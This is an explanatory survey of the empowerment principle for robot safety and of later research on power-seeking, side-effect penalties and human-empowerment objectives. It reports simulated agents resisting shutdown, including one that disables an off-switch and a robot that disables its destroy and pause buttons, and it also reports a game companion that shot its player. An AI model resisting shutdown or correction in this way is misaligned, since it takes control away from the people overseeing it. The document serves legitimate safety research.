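# Critiques and later uses of Christoph Salge's empowerment principle for AI safety

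## What did Salge and Polani propose, and what did they leave open?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent (an animal, a person or a robot) could affect what it perceives a fixed number of steps later. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. In 2017 two computer scientists, Christoph Salge of New York University and Daniel Polani of the University of Hertfordshire, proposed using it to guide robots that share homes and workplaces with people. Such a robot would act to maintain both its own influence on the world and that of the person beside it.

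In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) modelled their proposal on the rules that the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in 1942. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov later remarked that the laws describe what people want from any tool, which is for it to be safe, compliant and robust. Salge and Polani wanted robots to have those properties without relying on rules stated in words. They also wanted an approach that would work in situations no designer had foreseen and would handle danger better than a kill switch, since a robot that stops in the middle of a vital task can hurt someone.

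### Measuring influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005), twelve years before the proposal. They were looking for a single drive that could underlie many others. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank and a person with more money, and each gain brings more options. Othello players similarly try to keep many moves open. But a count of available moves overstates control if several moves lead to the same result, or if one move leads to unpredictable results. The measure also excludes effects that the agent never perceives. A neurosurgeon may know that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient has no meaningful control without ever noticing the result.

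Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated action as a kind of signalling. The agent sends a sequence of actions into the world, and some steps later a sensor reading comes back. The mutual information between the two is the number of bits that the reading reveals, on average, about the actions. Its size depends on how often the agent picks each sequence. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any such distribution over sequences can produce, and empowerment is the capacity of this particular channel:

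$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid r), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $r$ is the present state of the world, $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later, where $n$ is called the horizon. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the reading before anyone knows the actions, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they are known.

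If a panel has four buttons and each always lights a different lamp, an agent pressing them has an empowerment of 2 bits. When the agent presses all four equally often, the uncertainty about which lamp will light is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and knowing the button removes all of it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the general rule in their survey chapter *Empowerment* that, where nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. If two of the four buttons light the same lamp, empowerment drops to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

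An agent might have two buttons and two lamps, with faulty wiring that swaps the lamps 10% of the time. If the agent presses each button equally often, there is still 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will light. Knowing which button was pressed leaves $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.47 bits, of that uncertainty. Empowerment is therefore about 0.53 bits, so the fault removes nearly half of the 1 bit the agent would have with working wiring.

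The same calculation can steer an agent's behaviour. In the grid mazes of the early papers, an agent can step in four directions or stay put, so it has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. On open floor, these sequences end on 61 different squares, which gives an empowerment of 5.9 bits. From the closed end of a long, narrow corridor, they end on only six, which gives 2.6 bits. An agent that moves toward higher empowerment therefore walks out of the corridor without being given a destination.

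The agent does not have to use the options it has. The maximizing distribution is used only to calculate the value of each state. The agent compares the states its next action could lead to and moves to the one with the highest value. In Salge and Polani's example, the edge of a cliff offers an extra option, jumping, so the agent may well prefer to stand there. It will not jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom, where it would be broken or face a long climb back. If its footing is unreliable, a spot some way back from the edge has a higher value.

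Simple control problems give the idea some support. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) applied it to a cart with a hinged pole, a standard exercise in which the engineer normally specifies that the pole should stay upright. They specified no such goal, yet empowerment alone favoured the balanced position, where a small push still makes a difference. However, Salge and colleagues point out that the agent will not seek out the state somebody wants if that state is not highly empowered.

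### Three perspectives in place of three laws

Mathematically, the two ends of a channel can belong to different agents. Salge and Polani used this to define three quantities, all of which the robot raises through its own actions.

Robot empowerment measures how much the robot's actions can affect what its own sensors detect, and it stands in for the Third Law. A robot that has broken down can affect nothing, so its empowerment is zero. Avoiding zero empowerment therefore works like self-preservation, without a separate penalty for damage. In a 2013 experiment, a physical robot that followed a person around a room also maintained its own empowerment, and it stayed clear of walls and of a narrow gap that would have restricted its movement. Critics have since asked whether such a drive is a form of power-seeking.

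Human empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect what the person's sensors register, and it is the counterpart to the First Law. In one simulation, a person and a robot share a flat, continuous space divided by a laser beam. The beam stops the person but doesn't harm the robot, whose body can block it. Salge and Polani mapped the person's empowerment for every possible robot position. Empowerment is highest toward the right-hand wall, where the beam comes from, because a robot there casts a shadow that the person can walk through. It drops close to the person, where the robot would be in the way. Far from both the wall and the person, it is constant because nothing the robot does there affects the person.

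The peak appears only when the person is near the beam. From further away, the person could not reach the barrier within the horizon, so opening it would add nothing. The robot appears tactful because it steps in when the person might want to cross, even though nobody has told it that anyone does. But the scenario is a favourable one, with one person, one obstacle and a barrier whose removal can only help. A calculation based only on position over the next few steps would also favour opening a gate that parents keep shut at the top of a staircase, because the gate limits where a toddler can go.

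The remaining quantity, transfer empowerment, measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses. Salge and Polani added it because a robot with only the other two drives tends to drift away from the person it serves. In one simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, and transfer empowerment is high wherever the person is in view. A robot that maximizes it stays within the person's influence and responds consistently, so the person can learn which gestures produce which responses.

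Salge and Polani call transfer empowerment only a partial match for the Second Law. In the button panel example, wiring that always swaps the lamps carries one full bit, as much as wiring that never does. By the same reasoning, a robot that reliably does the opposite of what a gesture suggests has as much transfer empowerment as one that complies. The measure rewards predictability, which a person can turn into control with practice, but it doesn't require the robot to obey a spoken order. The paper also leaves open how to weigh the three quantities when they conflict.

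### The case against written rules

Salge and Polani had two reasons for proposing empowerment instead of a written rule such as "do no harm". The first was that the robots of 2017 could not connect a word such as "harm" to anything in their own sensors, let alone interpret any order a person might give. The second was that people disagree about what the word means, a problem that would remain even if robots understood language perfectly. Courts argue over what counts as harm, and people have debated how to interpret short amendments to the US constitution for decades.

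The first reason no longer holds, because language models let robots act on a sentence about safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes robots controlled by vision-language models, which process images and text together, and steers these models with written lists of rules, or constitutions. Its ASIMOV Benchmark draws on real scenes and hospital injury reports. The best constitution, which the researchers generated automatically from data, brought the model to 84.3% alignment with the benchmark, higher than with constitutions written by people or with none. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that by July 2026 a humanoid told to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf could walk over and do it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the reasoning model in the same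 family halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

The second reason still holds. The top score in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* was 84.3%, which leaves about one case in six wrong. This is partly because the models still hallucinate and give way to adversarial prompts, but some of the difficulty lies in the rules. A surgeon's incision injures the patient, so the First Law, taken literally, rules out surgery, and anyone who adds an exception must then define what counts as surgery. The benchmark that Parada introduced alongside the 2026 models scores them partly on whether they ask a human to step in when they are uncertain. This is sensible to measure, and it implies that the instruction and the scene together do not always determine what the model should do.

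So the argument for a measure that doesn't rely on language is weaker than it was in 2017. The only remaining reason to want one is that language is ambiguous, and empowerment probably doesn't avoid ambiguity either, because someone still has to decide what to include in the calculation.

### What the authors conceded

The horizon is one of those decisions, and Salge and Polani call it the central free parameter. A short horizon is enough for a robot that stops a bullet or prevents a fall into a pit, but it is no use for anything that restricts people now and benefits them later, such as environmental law. In a computer game, Salge and colleagues had given the player a companion character that ran on empowerment and looked two or three steps ahead. Salge explained in a Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, that a player with ten health points could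 lose eight or nine without losing any ability within those few steps. The companion therefore calculated the same value for shooting the player as for not shooting, and sometimes shot the player.

The team fixed this by changing the model so that losing health reduced what the player could do. The fix worked, but someone had to notice the bad behaviour and then specify by hand how injury affects a person. This amounts to defining much of what "harm" means, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

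The choice of sensors matters as much because, as Salge and Polani acknowledge, the sensors a designer attributes to the human determine which of the human's capacities the robot will protect. An agent whose model registers only position will value only mobility. If a robot represents a person that way, damage to the person's sight or hearing does not change their calculated empowerment unless it also affects movement.

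The robot also needs a model of the person. It must identify the person in the scene, the actions open to them, and how they perceive the results. Salge and Polani admit that this is not a trivial problem, and errors in the model cause odd behavior. In the game, they first assumed that the player acted at random, which included shooting the companion, so the companion kept out of the player's line of fire. They replaced this with what they called a trust assumption, under which the player never takes an action that would destroy the companion's empowerment. That is reasonable in a cooperative game, but a robot among strangers would need better grounds for it.

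Empowerment is also hard to compute. Five possible actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten, and a real body has far more than five actions. Salge and Polani listed several shortcuts, including sampling, pruning and neural networks, and expected better ones to follow. But Salge told Quanta Magazine that computation was the main obstacle to running the combined human-and-robot version on a real machine. Eight years later, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, still described empowerment as hard to compute and built a different measure.

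A less visible limit is that the usual calculation is open-loop, meaning that every action is fixed in advance and only the sensor state at the end is considered. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that allowing for feedback would change little in most scenarios. By 2017, however, Salge and Polani had found in their own simulations that transfer empowerment rises steeply when one party reacts to the other. They concluded that the measure needs action sequences that can respond to events along the way, but they did not supply them. For the same reason, they said that their paper did not treat true multi-agent empowerment.

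The paper claims less than its title suggests. Salge and Polani state that their heuristics are not a complete and sufficient account of ethical robot behaviour, and they treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main job. An example in which the robot helps an empowered person do something wicked therefore does not refute their claim, but one in which it fails to keep its own user safe, or takes control away from that user, does count against it.

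## Is an agent that maximizes empowerment seeking power?

In AI safety, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different goals. A robot that maximizes its own empowerment does this by design, because its goal is a measure of its own influence. It is harder to tell whether a robot with some other goal, such as fetching coffee or raising a person's empowerment, will seek power. It might do so because power helps with the goal, and the computer scientist Alexander Turner has tried to establish mathematically when that happens.

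How much power an empowerment-maximizing robot seeks depends heavily on its horizon, or how far ahead it looks. A robot that looks five steps ahead keeps out of dead ends and away from cliffs, which is little cause for concern. Over a horizon of months, money and spare parts would also widen the range of states it could reach. Salge and Polani's robot needs a long horizon to protect people from slow harms, and if it used the same horizon for its own empowerment, its drive to preserve itself would become a drive to acquire things.

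### The case for penalizing empowerment

A year before Salge and Polani's proposal, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered the opposite, subtracting empowerment from a robot's reward to prevent side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path, and no designer can list in advance everything it might break. It might be safer to keep the robot out of positions from which it could do much damage. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. Empowerment seemed to capture how much a robot could do from its position, since an agent locked in a small room has less of it than an agent with the key.

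Amodei and colleagues found three problems with penalizing empowerment. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. An observer who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximum empowerment, even if nobody reads the notes. And an agent that wants less empowerment may smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. They concluded that the penalty would not work as written, but thought it was encouraging that such a simple measure could capture a general notion of influence.

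The button and observer examples are also problems for anyone who wants to maximize empowerment. They show that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls what happens, regardless of how much is at stake. A robot that maximizes it is seeking an odd kind of power, because it would value the switch for a million houses no more than the switch for a lamp.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) adds that maximizing empowerment would discourage irreversible damage but also encourage interference. Turner gave an example of interference in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A robot stands beside a conveyor belt as a piece of sushi is about to fall off the end. If the robot is trying to keep its options open, it will grab the sushi, whether or not anyone wants it saved.

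### POWER and the theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what agents with other goals tend to do. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and a reward function gives each state a number. Their measure, POWER, is the average over many reward functions of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state:

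$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution the reward function $R$ is drawn from, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward an optimal agent collects starting from state $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, from almost nothing when $\gamma$ is near 0 to almost as much as immediate rewards when it is near 1. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control which state it starts in, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step.

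Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single final state, in which the robot is off. The right branch leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the robot can settle permanently in any one of them. Each of the four final states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the robot cares only about the long run. It can expect a reward of 1/2 on the left, the average of one draw, and 3/4 on the right, the average of the best of three draws. These are the branches' POWER values. Their empowerment is 0 and $\log_2 3$ (about 1.58) bits, respectively. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an optimal robot goes right three times in four.

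The theorem does not depend on uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Four different rewards can be arranged over the four final states in 24 ways, and the highest reward falls on the "off" state in 6 of them and on a room in the other 18. In the general proof, whenever an arrangement favours the smaller branch, swapping the reward of "off" with that of a particular room produces an arrangement that favours the larger branch. So at least half of the arrangements that favour either branch favour the larger one, which is what "most reward functions" means in the paper.

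The main theorem applies this argument to the states, or cycles of states, in which an agent can end up. It assumes that the world is finite, that the agent sees all of it, and that the agent acts optimally to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future. The larger set of end points must contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and neither may overlap with the agent's remaining options. A companion result holds for every discount rate, but it requires the copy to include everything that happens along the way, a condition few real environments would meet.

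Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave. Staying on leads to many other end points, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which a player who survives can reach thousands of end points that a player caught by a ghost cannot. But Turner accepted in the AXRP interview that the result need not hold if every game ends on the same screen. The result therefore depends on which outcomes the modeller counts as different.

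It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the same case. The example in the interview was an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. It could spend a step upgrading its teleporter to reach that spot too, but for almost any destination it does better to go there directly. A robot that values reachable states for their own sake would always upgrade first.

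### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues compared POWER with empowerment in an appendix, and mainly criticized empowerment for its dependence on the horizon. Suppose a robot must move at every step and starts in a hub with three rooms that open only onto the hub. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the three rooms, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number it must be back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values however long the horizon is. POWER avoids this problem. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a far-sighted robot spends half its time in the hub, where the reward averages 1/2, and half in the best room, where it averages 3/4, so its POWER is 5/8.

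Turner and colleagues also complained that empowerment measures only control over the final state. Suppose each of two corridors leads to a different exit in one building, while both corridors lead to both exits in another. After one step the robot can be in either corridor, and after two it can be at either exit, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon. But it can choose its corridor and exit independently only in the second building. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1/2, POWER is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the whole path instead of the last state could repair empowerment.

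The appendix does not deal with randomness, but the measures differ there as well. The faulty two-button panel described earlier, which swaps its lamps 10% of the time, has an empowerment of 0.53 bits instead of 1. If each lamp stays lit for good and its reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the fault lowers POWER only from 0.667 to 0.633. An agent with no control would have a POWER of 0.5, so the fault removes a fifth of the agent's advantage as measured by POWER and nearly half as measured by empowerment. Noise can therefore make it much harder to tell which button an agent pressed without greatly reducing the reward the agent can expect.

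POWER also depends on arbitrary choices. It replaces empowerment's horizon with a discount rate and a distribution over reward functions, and the distribution can completely change which states have the most POWER. For example, if every reward function in the distribution rewards only being off, the "off" state has the highest POWER.

### Penalizing changes in ability

Turner's work on POWER grew out of a method for preventing side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give a robot its task together with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes the robot for changing how well it could pursue those goals:

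$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the reward the robot could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide this sum by the robot's total ability on all the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. They then multiply the result by a number $\lambda$, which sets how strict the penalty is, and subtract it from the reward for the task. Because of the absolute value bars, gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. This also removes the incentive that worried Amodei and colleagues, since smashing a vase to get rid of an option changes the robot's ability and is therefore penalized.

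One experiment shows why the penalty needs absolute-value bars, which make it count gains in ability as well as losses. A robot in a small grid world gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but it will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch costs 2 points on a score that the robot does not see, so the best it can do is accept shutdown and score 0. An ordinary learning agent disabled the switch and finished with −1. An AUP agent with 30 random auxiliary goals and a $\lambda$ of 0.67, which could plan nine steps ahead, left the switch alone. When Turner and colleagues changed the penalty to count only losses, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on reduces none of its abilities. A version of AUP that compared outcomes only one step ahead also failed unless $\lambda$ was above 1.

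By contrast, the robot empowerment drive favours disabling the switch, because shutdown would reduce the robot's empowerment to zero. The other two drives in Salge and Polani's design could outweigh it.

AUP has also worked outside toy grids, though unevenly. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die and the agent can wreck them by walking past. On the task with the most random change, AUP with a single auxiliary goal earned 111% as much reward as the same learning algorithm without the penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. On another task it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and when the researchers raised $\lambda$ far enough, the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs,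 which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

AUP and robot empowerment are both limited because they measure what the robot can do but not what the person can do. Turner explained in the AXRP interview that a robot's possible actions are known, whereas a human's are hard to specify. The robot's abilities can stand in for the person's only if the person can redirect the robot. If a robot locks a door and has the key, its own abilities barely change, so AUP would hardly penalize it, but the person on the other side loses the use of a room.

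### How far the theorems reach

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that results like Turner's give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. One of his objections is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. They show that a good reward function has many bad rearrangements, which implies at most that designers should choose reward functions with some care.

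*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates the point with someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. This person would rob her if the two values were swapped, but it does not follow that they could easily have become a robber, and adding more crimes to the list would not make that more likely. Likewise, counting the ways to rearrange an agent's values does not show how probable each arrangement is. Turner and colleagues had conceded this in their paper, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objection is sound, so the figure of three in four from the fork applies to a robot whose goals are chosen at random.

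Thorstad also proposes a simple fix, to show that something is wrong with the counting. The fix replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing except, say, count sheep. With ten standby modes in place of one "off" state, the optimal robot would go left at the fork 10 times in 13. If that result is credible, the danger is easy to remove, but if it isn't, because any sensible agent would regard the ten modes as much the same, then the original count also proved little. A robot that maximizes its own empowerment really would go to Dreamland, provided its sensors could tell the modes apart, since ten reachable states are worth 3.32 bits and three rooms only 1.58.

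Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also doesn't show that it would take over. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad points out that wanting to keep some options open is a much weaker desire than wanting them badly enough to disempower everyone else.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time and considers any agent that maximizes expected utility, with goals drawn at random. Power is useful for most such goals. But in many situations, ranking the agent's options by power requires knowing something about its goals, so the result alone can't be used to predict what it will choose. Prediction is easier when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because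 that option includes almost anything the others could provide. A household robot choosing between the kitchen and the garage rarely has such an option. Empowerment, however, assigns a number to every state, so a robot that maximizes it can always rank its options.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extended the results to agents that are not optimal and cannot fully observe their environment. Turner has since become one of the sharper critics of the work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that had presented the original results. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Reward shapes an agent's behaviour in training, but the trained agent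 does not necessarily pursue reward.

That criticism does not apply to a robot built to Salge and Polani's design, which calculates empowerment directly and acts on the result, so the goal it acts on is the one its designer wrote down. Thorstad's point about designers does not apply either, because the designer has deliberately chosen a goal that favours power.

The theorems reveal very little about whether a robot that only raises human empowerment would seek power. They cover most rearrangements of a reward function, but this robot has one particular reward function, which may be an exception. Answering the question requires examining the goal itself. A robot that can block a laser beam for someone has a reason to stay on, which fits Salge and Polani's conjecture that self-preservation might follow from serving people. A robot that is mainly in people's way has a reason to switch off.

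## What happens when one party's empowerment costs another's?

Salge and Polani's robot tries to raise both its own empowerment and that of the person it serves, but sometimes it can't do both. It can also help one person at another's expense, for example by pushing a box out of one person's way and into someone else's. A robot built on the principle needs a way to resolve these conflicts. Salge and Polani addressed only the conflict between robot and person, and their solution was a conjecture.

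### Control of shared things

In one of the simulations in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of a person, so the person can stop the robot by stepping toward it. In a ring around the person at that distance, transfer empowerment is higher and robot empowerment begins to fall. Salge and Polani concluded that control of a shared variable, here the robot's position, is a limited resource. If one party has full control of it, the other has none. This is one reason they wanted the robot to raise the person's influence on what the robot senses. A robot rewarded for influencing what the person senses would have a reason to take control away from the person.

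The claim holds only for control that both parties are using. Suppose a corridor lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. The person has 1 bit of control over the lamp as long as the robot leaves its switch alone, and the robot has 1 bit as long as the person leaves theirs alone. Both can therefore have a full bit at once, provided that neither uses it. If the robot starts flipping its switch at random, the person's control drops to 0 bits, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever the person does.

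Stavrianos and Turner proved a similar result for POWER in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). They defined a player's POWER as the best reward the player could expect against the other players' current strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals. In constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER adds up to at least that total. It equals the total only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the rewards add up to 0. But two beginners both make mistakes that perfect play would punish, so each has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2. As they improve, they make fewer of these mistakes and the sum falls toward 0.

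So competition for power should get fiercer as the competitors get more capable, at least when their interests are directly opposed. The interests of a household robot and its owner rarely are. Stavrianos suspected, but did not prove, that players who all want the same thing can each have as much POWER as the game allows. The amount of conflict depends on how far the players' goals diverge, and empowerment doesn't represent goals.

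### Ranking the robot against the person

Asimov's laws suggest a strict order in which the robot raises human empowerment first and considers the other two quantities only to break ties. Salge and Polani rejected this order because the robot can nearly always find some small way to raise human empowerment further. Ties would almost never occur, so the robot would ignore the other two quantities.

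Salge and Polani also thought that a strict order would lead to bad decisions. The companion character in their computer game used a weighted sum of the quantities and looked two steps ahead. When two enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion first moved out of danger, then rescued the player, and only then defended itself. This breaks Asimov's order, but the player had more health and suffered only minor damage. They argue that a player might well accept losing a life point to keep a companion. The argument depends on the companion predicting the damage correctly, and such predictions can go badly wrong, as they did with the companion that sometimes shot the player.

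Their other example is a choice between giving one person a scratch and letting every robot on Earth be destroyed. A strict order would spare the person the scratch and let the robots be destroyed. Most people would accept the scratch, and so would a robot that used a weighted sum with suitable weights. But Salge and Polani found no principled way to choose the weights. They expected a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment, but had no particular ratio in mind.

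Salge and Polani then argued that losing all the robots would be bad because people would suffer for it later. No robots would be left to carry out commands or prevent injuries, and rebuilding them would take years of work. Measured over a long enough horizon, human empowerment would be lower as a result. They therefore conjectured that a robot would preserve itself and respond to people if it maximized human empowerment alone and looked far enough ahead. The other two quantities would be short-term substitutes for that calculation, which would also determine their weights.

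This would solve the problem of arbitrary weights, but it also describes power-seeking as a means to an end, which Salge and Polani present as a benefit. Power-seeking is a benefit when it keeps a robot away from a staircase, but they don't address cases where a person is trying to get rid of the robot.

### Counting attainable goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) examines that case. Its robot's only objective is long-term human power, with no task and no drive to protect itself. Before they could work out what the robot would do, Heitzig and Potham replaced channel capacity, which they thought had no clear connection to people getting what they want.

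For example, suppose a person has two buttons, each of which delivers a different prize. The person has 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose that each button instead delivers one of two prizes, chosen by a coin toss, and that all four prizes are different. The person still has 1 bit, because the prize always reveals which button they pressed. But someone who wants one particular prize can now get it only half the time.

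Heitzig and Potham's measure starts from a list of goals the person might have. For each goal $g$, the robot estimates $C_g$, the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced a little for each step of delay. The person's power in bits is then

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable goals. They argue that 2 is a natural value. A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as their empowerment. With the coin-toss buttons, each of the four prizes has a $C_g$ of 1/2, so the sum is 1 and the person has 0 bits.

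Unlike channel capacity, the measure also accounts for human error. A robot that maximized channel capacity would give a person as many options as possible and carry out every command immediately. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops adding options when the person would choose wrongly too often, and it sometimes asks for confirmation. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%, asking once before acting raises $C_g$ from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again would lower it slightly.

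These improvements require more information, because the robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the result, since a goal with many variants is counted many times. In 2025, they tried an earlier version of the measure in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. They found that in all five training runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told which square the person wanted.

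### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham tested whether such a robot would let people stop it by giving it a pause button and a destroy button, and letting it disable either one. In their model, each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because pressing it is one more thing the person can choose to do. But pressing a button also deprives the person of the robot's help, temporarily for the pause button and permanently for the destroy button.

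For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables both if it expects the person to press the buttons too often, or if its help adds enough to the person's power. In one numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button working as long as it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. It leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that the person will press it is negligible.

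That figure of one in eleven probably makes the robot look safer than it is. The appendix treats the value of a situation as a power of the number of bits the person has, but the paper's formula for long-term power is exponential in bits, which makes large losses far more serious. With the exponential formula and both of its inequality settings at 1, a robot whose help is worth ten bits leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to use it less than about once in a thousand steps, while a robot whose help is worth one bit always leaves it working.

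The result supports half of Salge and Polani's conjecture, since a robot whose only goal is human power does protect itself. The test is indirect because the measure is different, but channel capacity would probably lead to the same behaviour, since a person who destroys a useful robot has fewer options afterwards, however they are counted. The robot's self-preservation also goes further than Asimov's laws allow, since they normally require a robot to obey an order to destroy itself. Heitzig and Potham's robot prevents such an order from taking effect because it calculates that the person is better off keeping the robot than having the choice to destroy it.

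Responsiveness, the other half of the conjecture, is less certain. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would commit in advance to reacting to commands in particular ways, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. This result relies on the robot's model of what people believe about it. Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot maximizing channel capacity would have no such model and so no reason to make commitments.

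Heitzig and Potham also warn of what they call inadvertent power-seeking. A robot that does research and shares everything it finds may still gain more power than people do, because it may be the only one able to understand some of the results. They consider it debatable whether this matters if human power is rising too. Their button model suggests that it does, because knowledge that only the robot can use makes its help more valuable, which gives it less reason to let people pause it. They suggest having the robot assume that it might break down or turn against people, which would discourage it from making people depend on it, but they give no results for this change.

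### Helping one person at a bystander's expense

A personal assistant usually serves one person among several. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured what happens to a bystander whom the assistant's objective leaves out. They used effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the behaviour actually followed. If $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less, then the loss the assistant causes is

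$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. To estimate effective empowerment, Yang and colleagues simulated each action the bystander could take, let everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, and measured how much the bystander's final position revealed about that action. The estimate therefore depends on how the boxes and walls currently restrict the bystander, but not on how the trained assistant would react during those three steps.

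Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of five-by-five grids containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal square and get a new goal when they arrive. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to get the user to their goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although they gave that assistant the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with standard errors.

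| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

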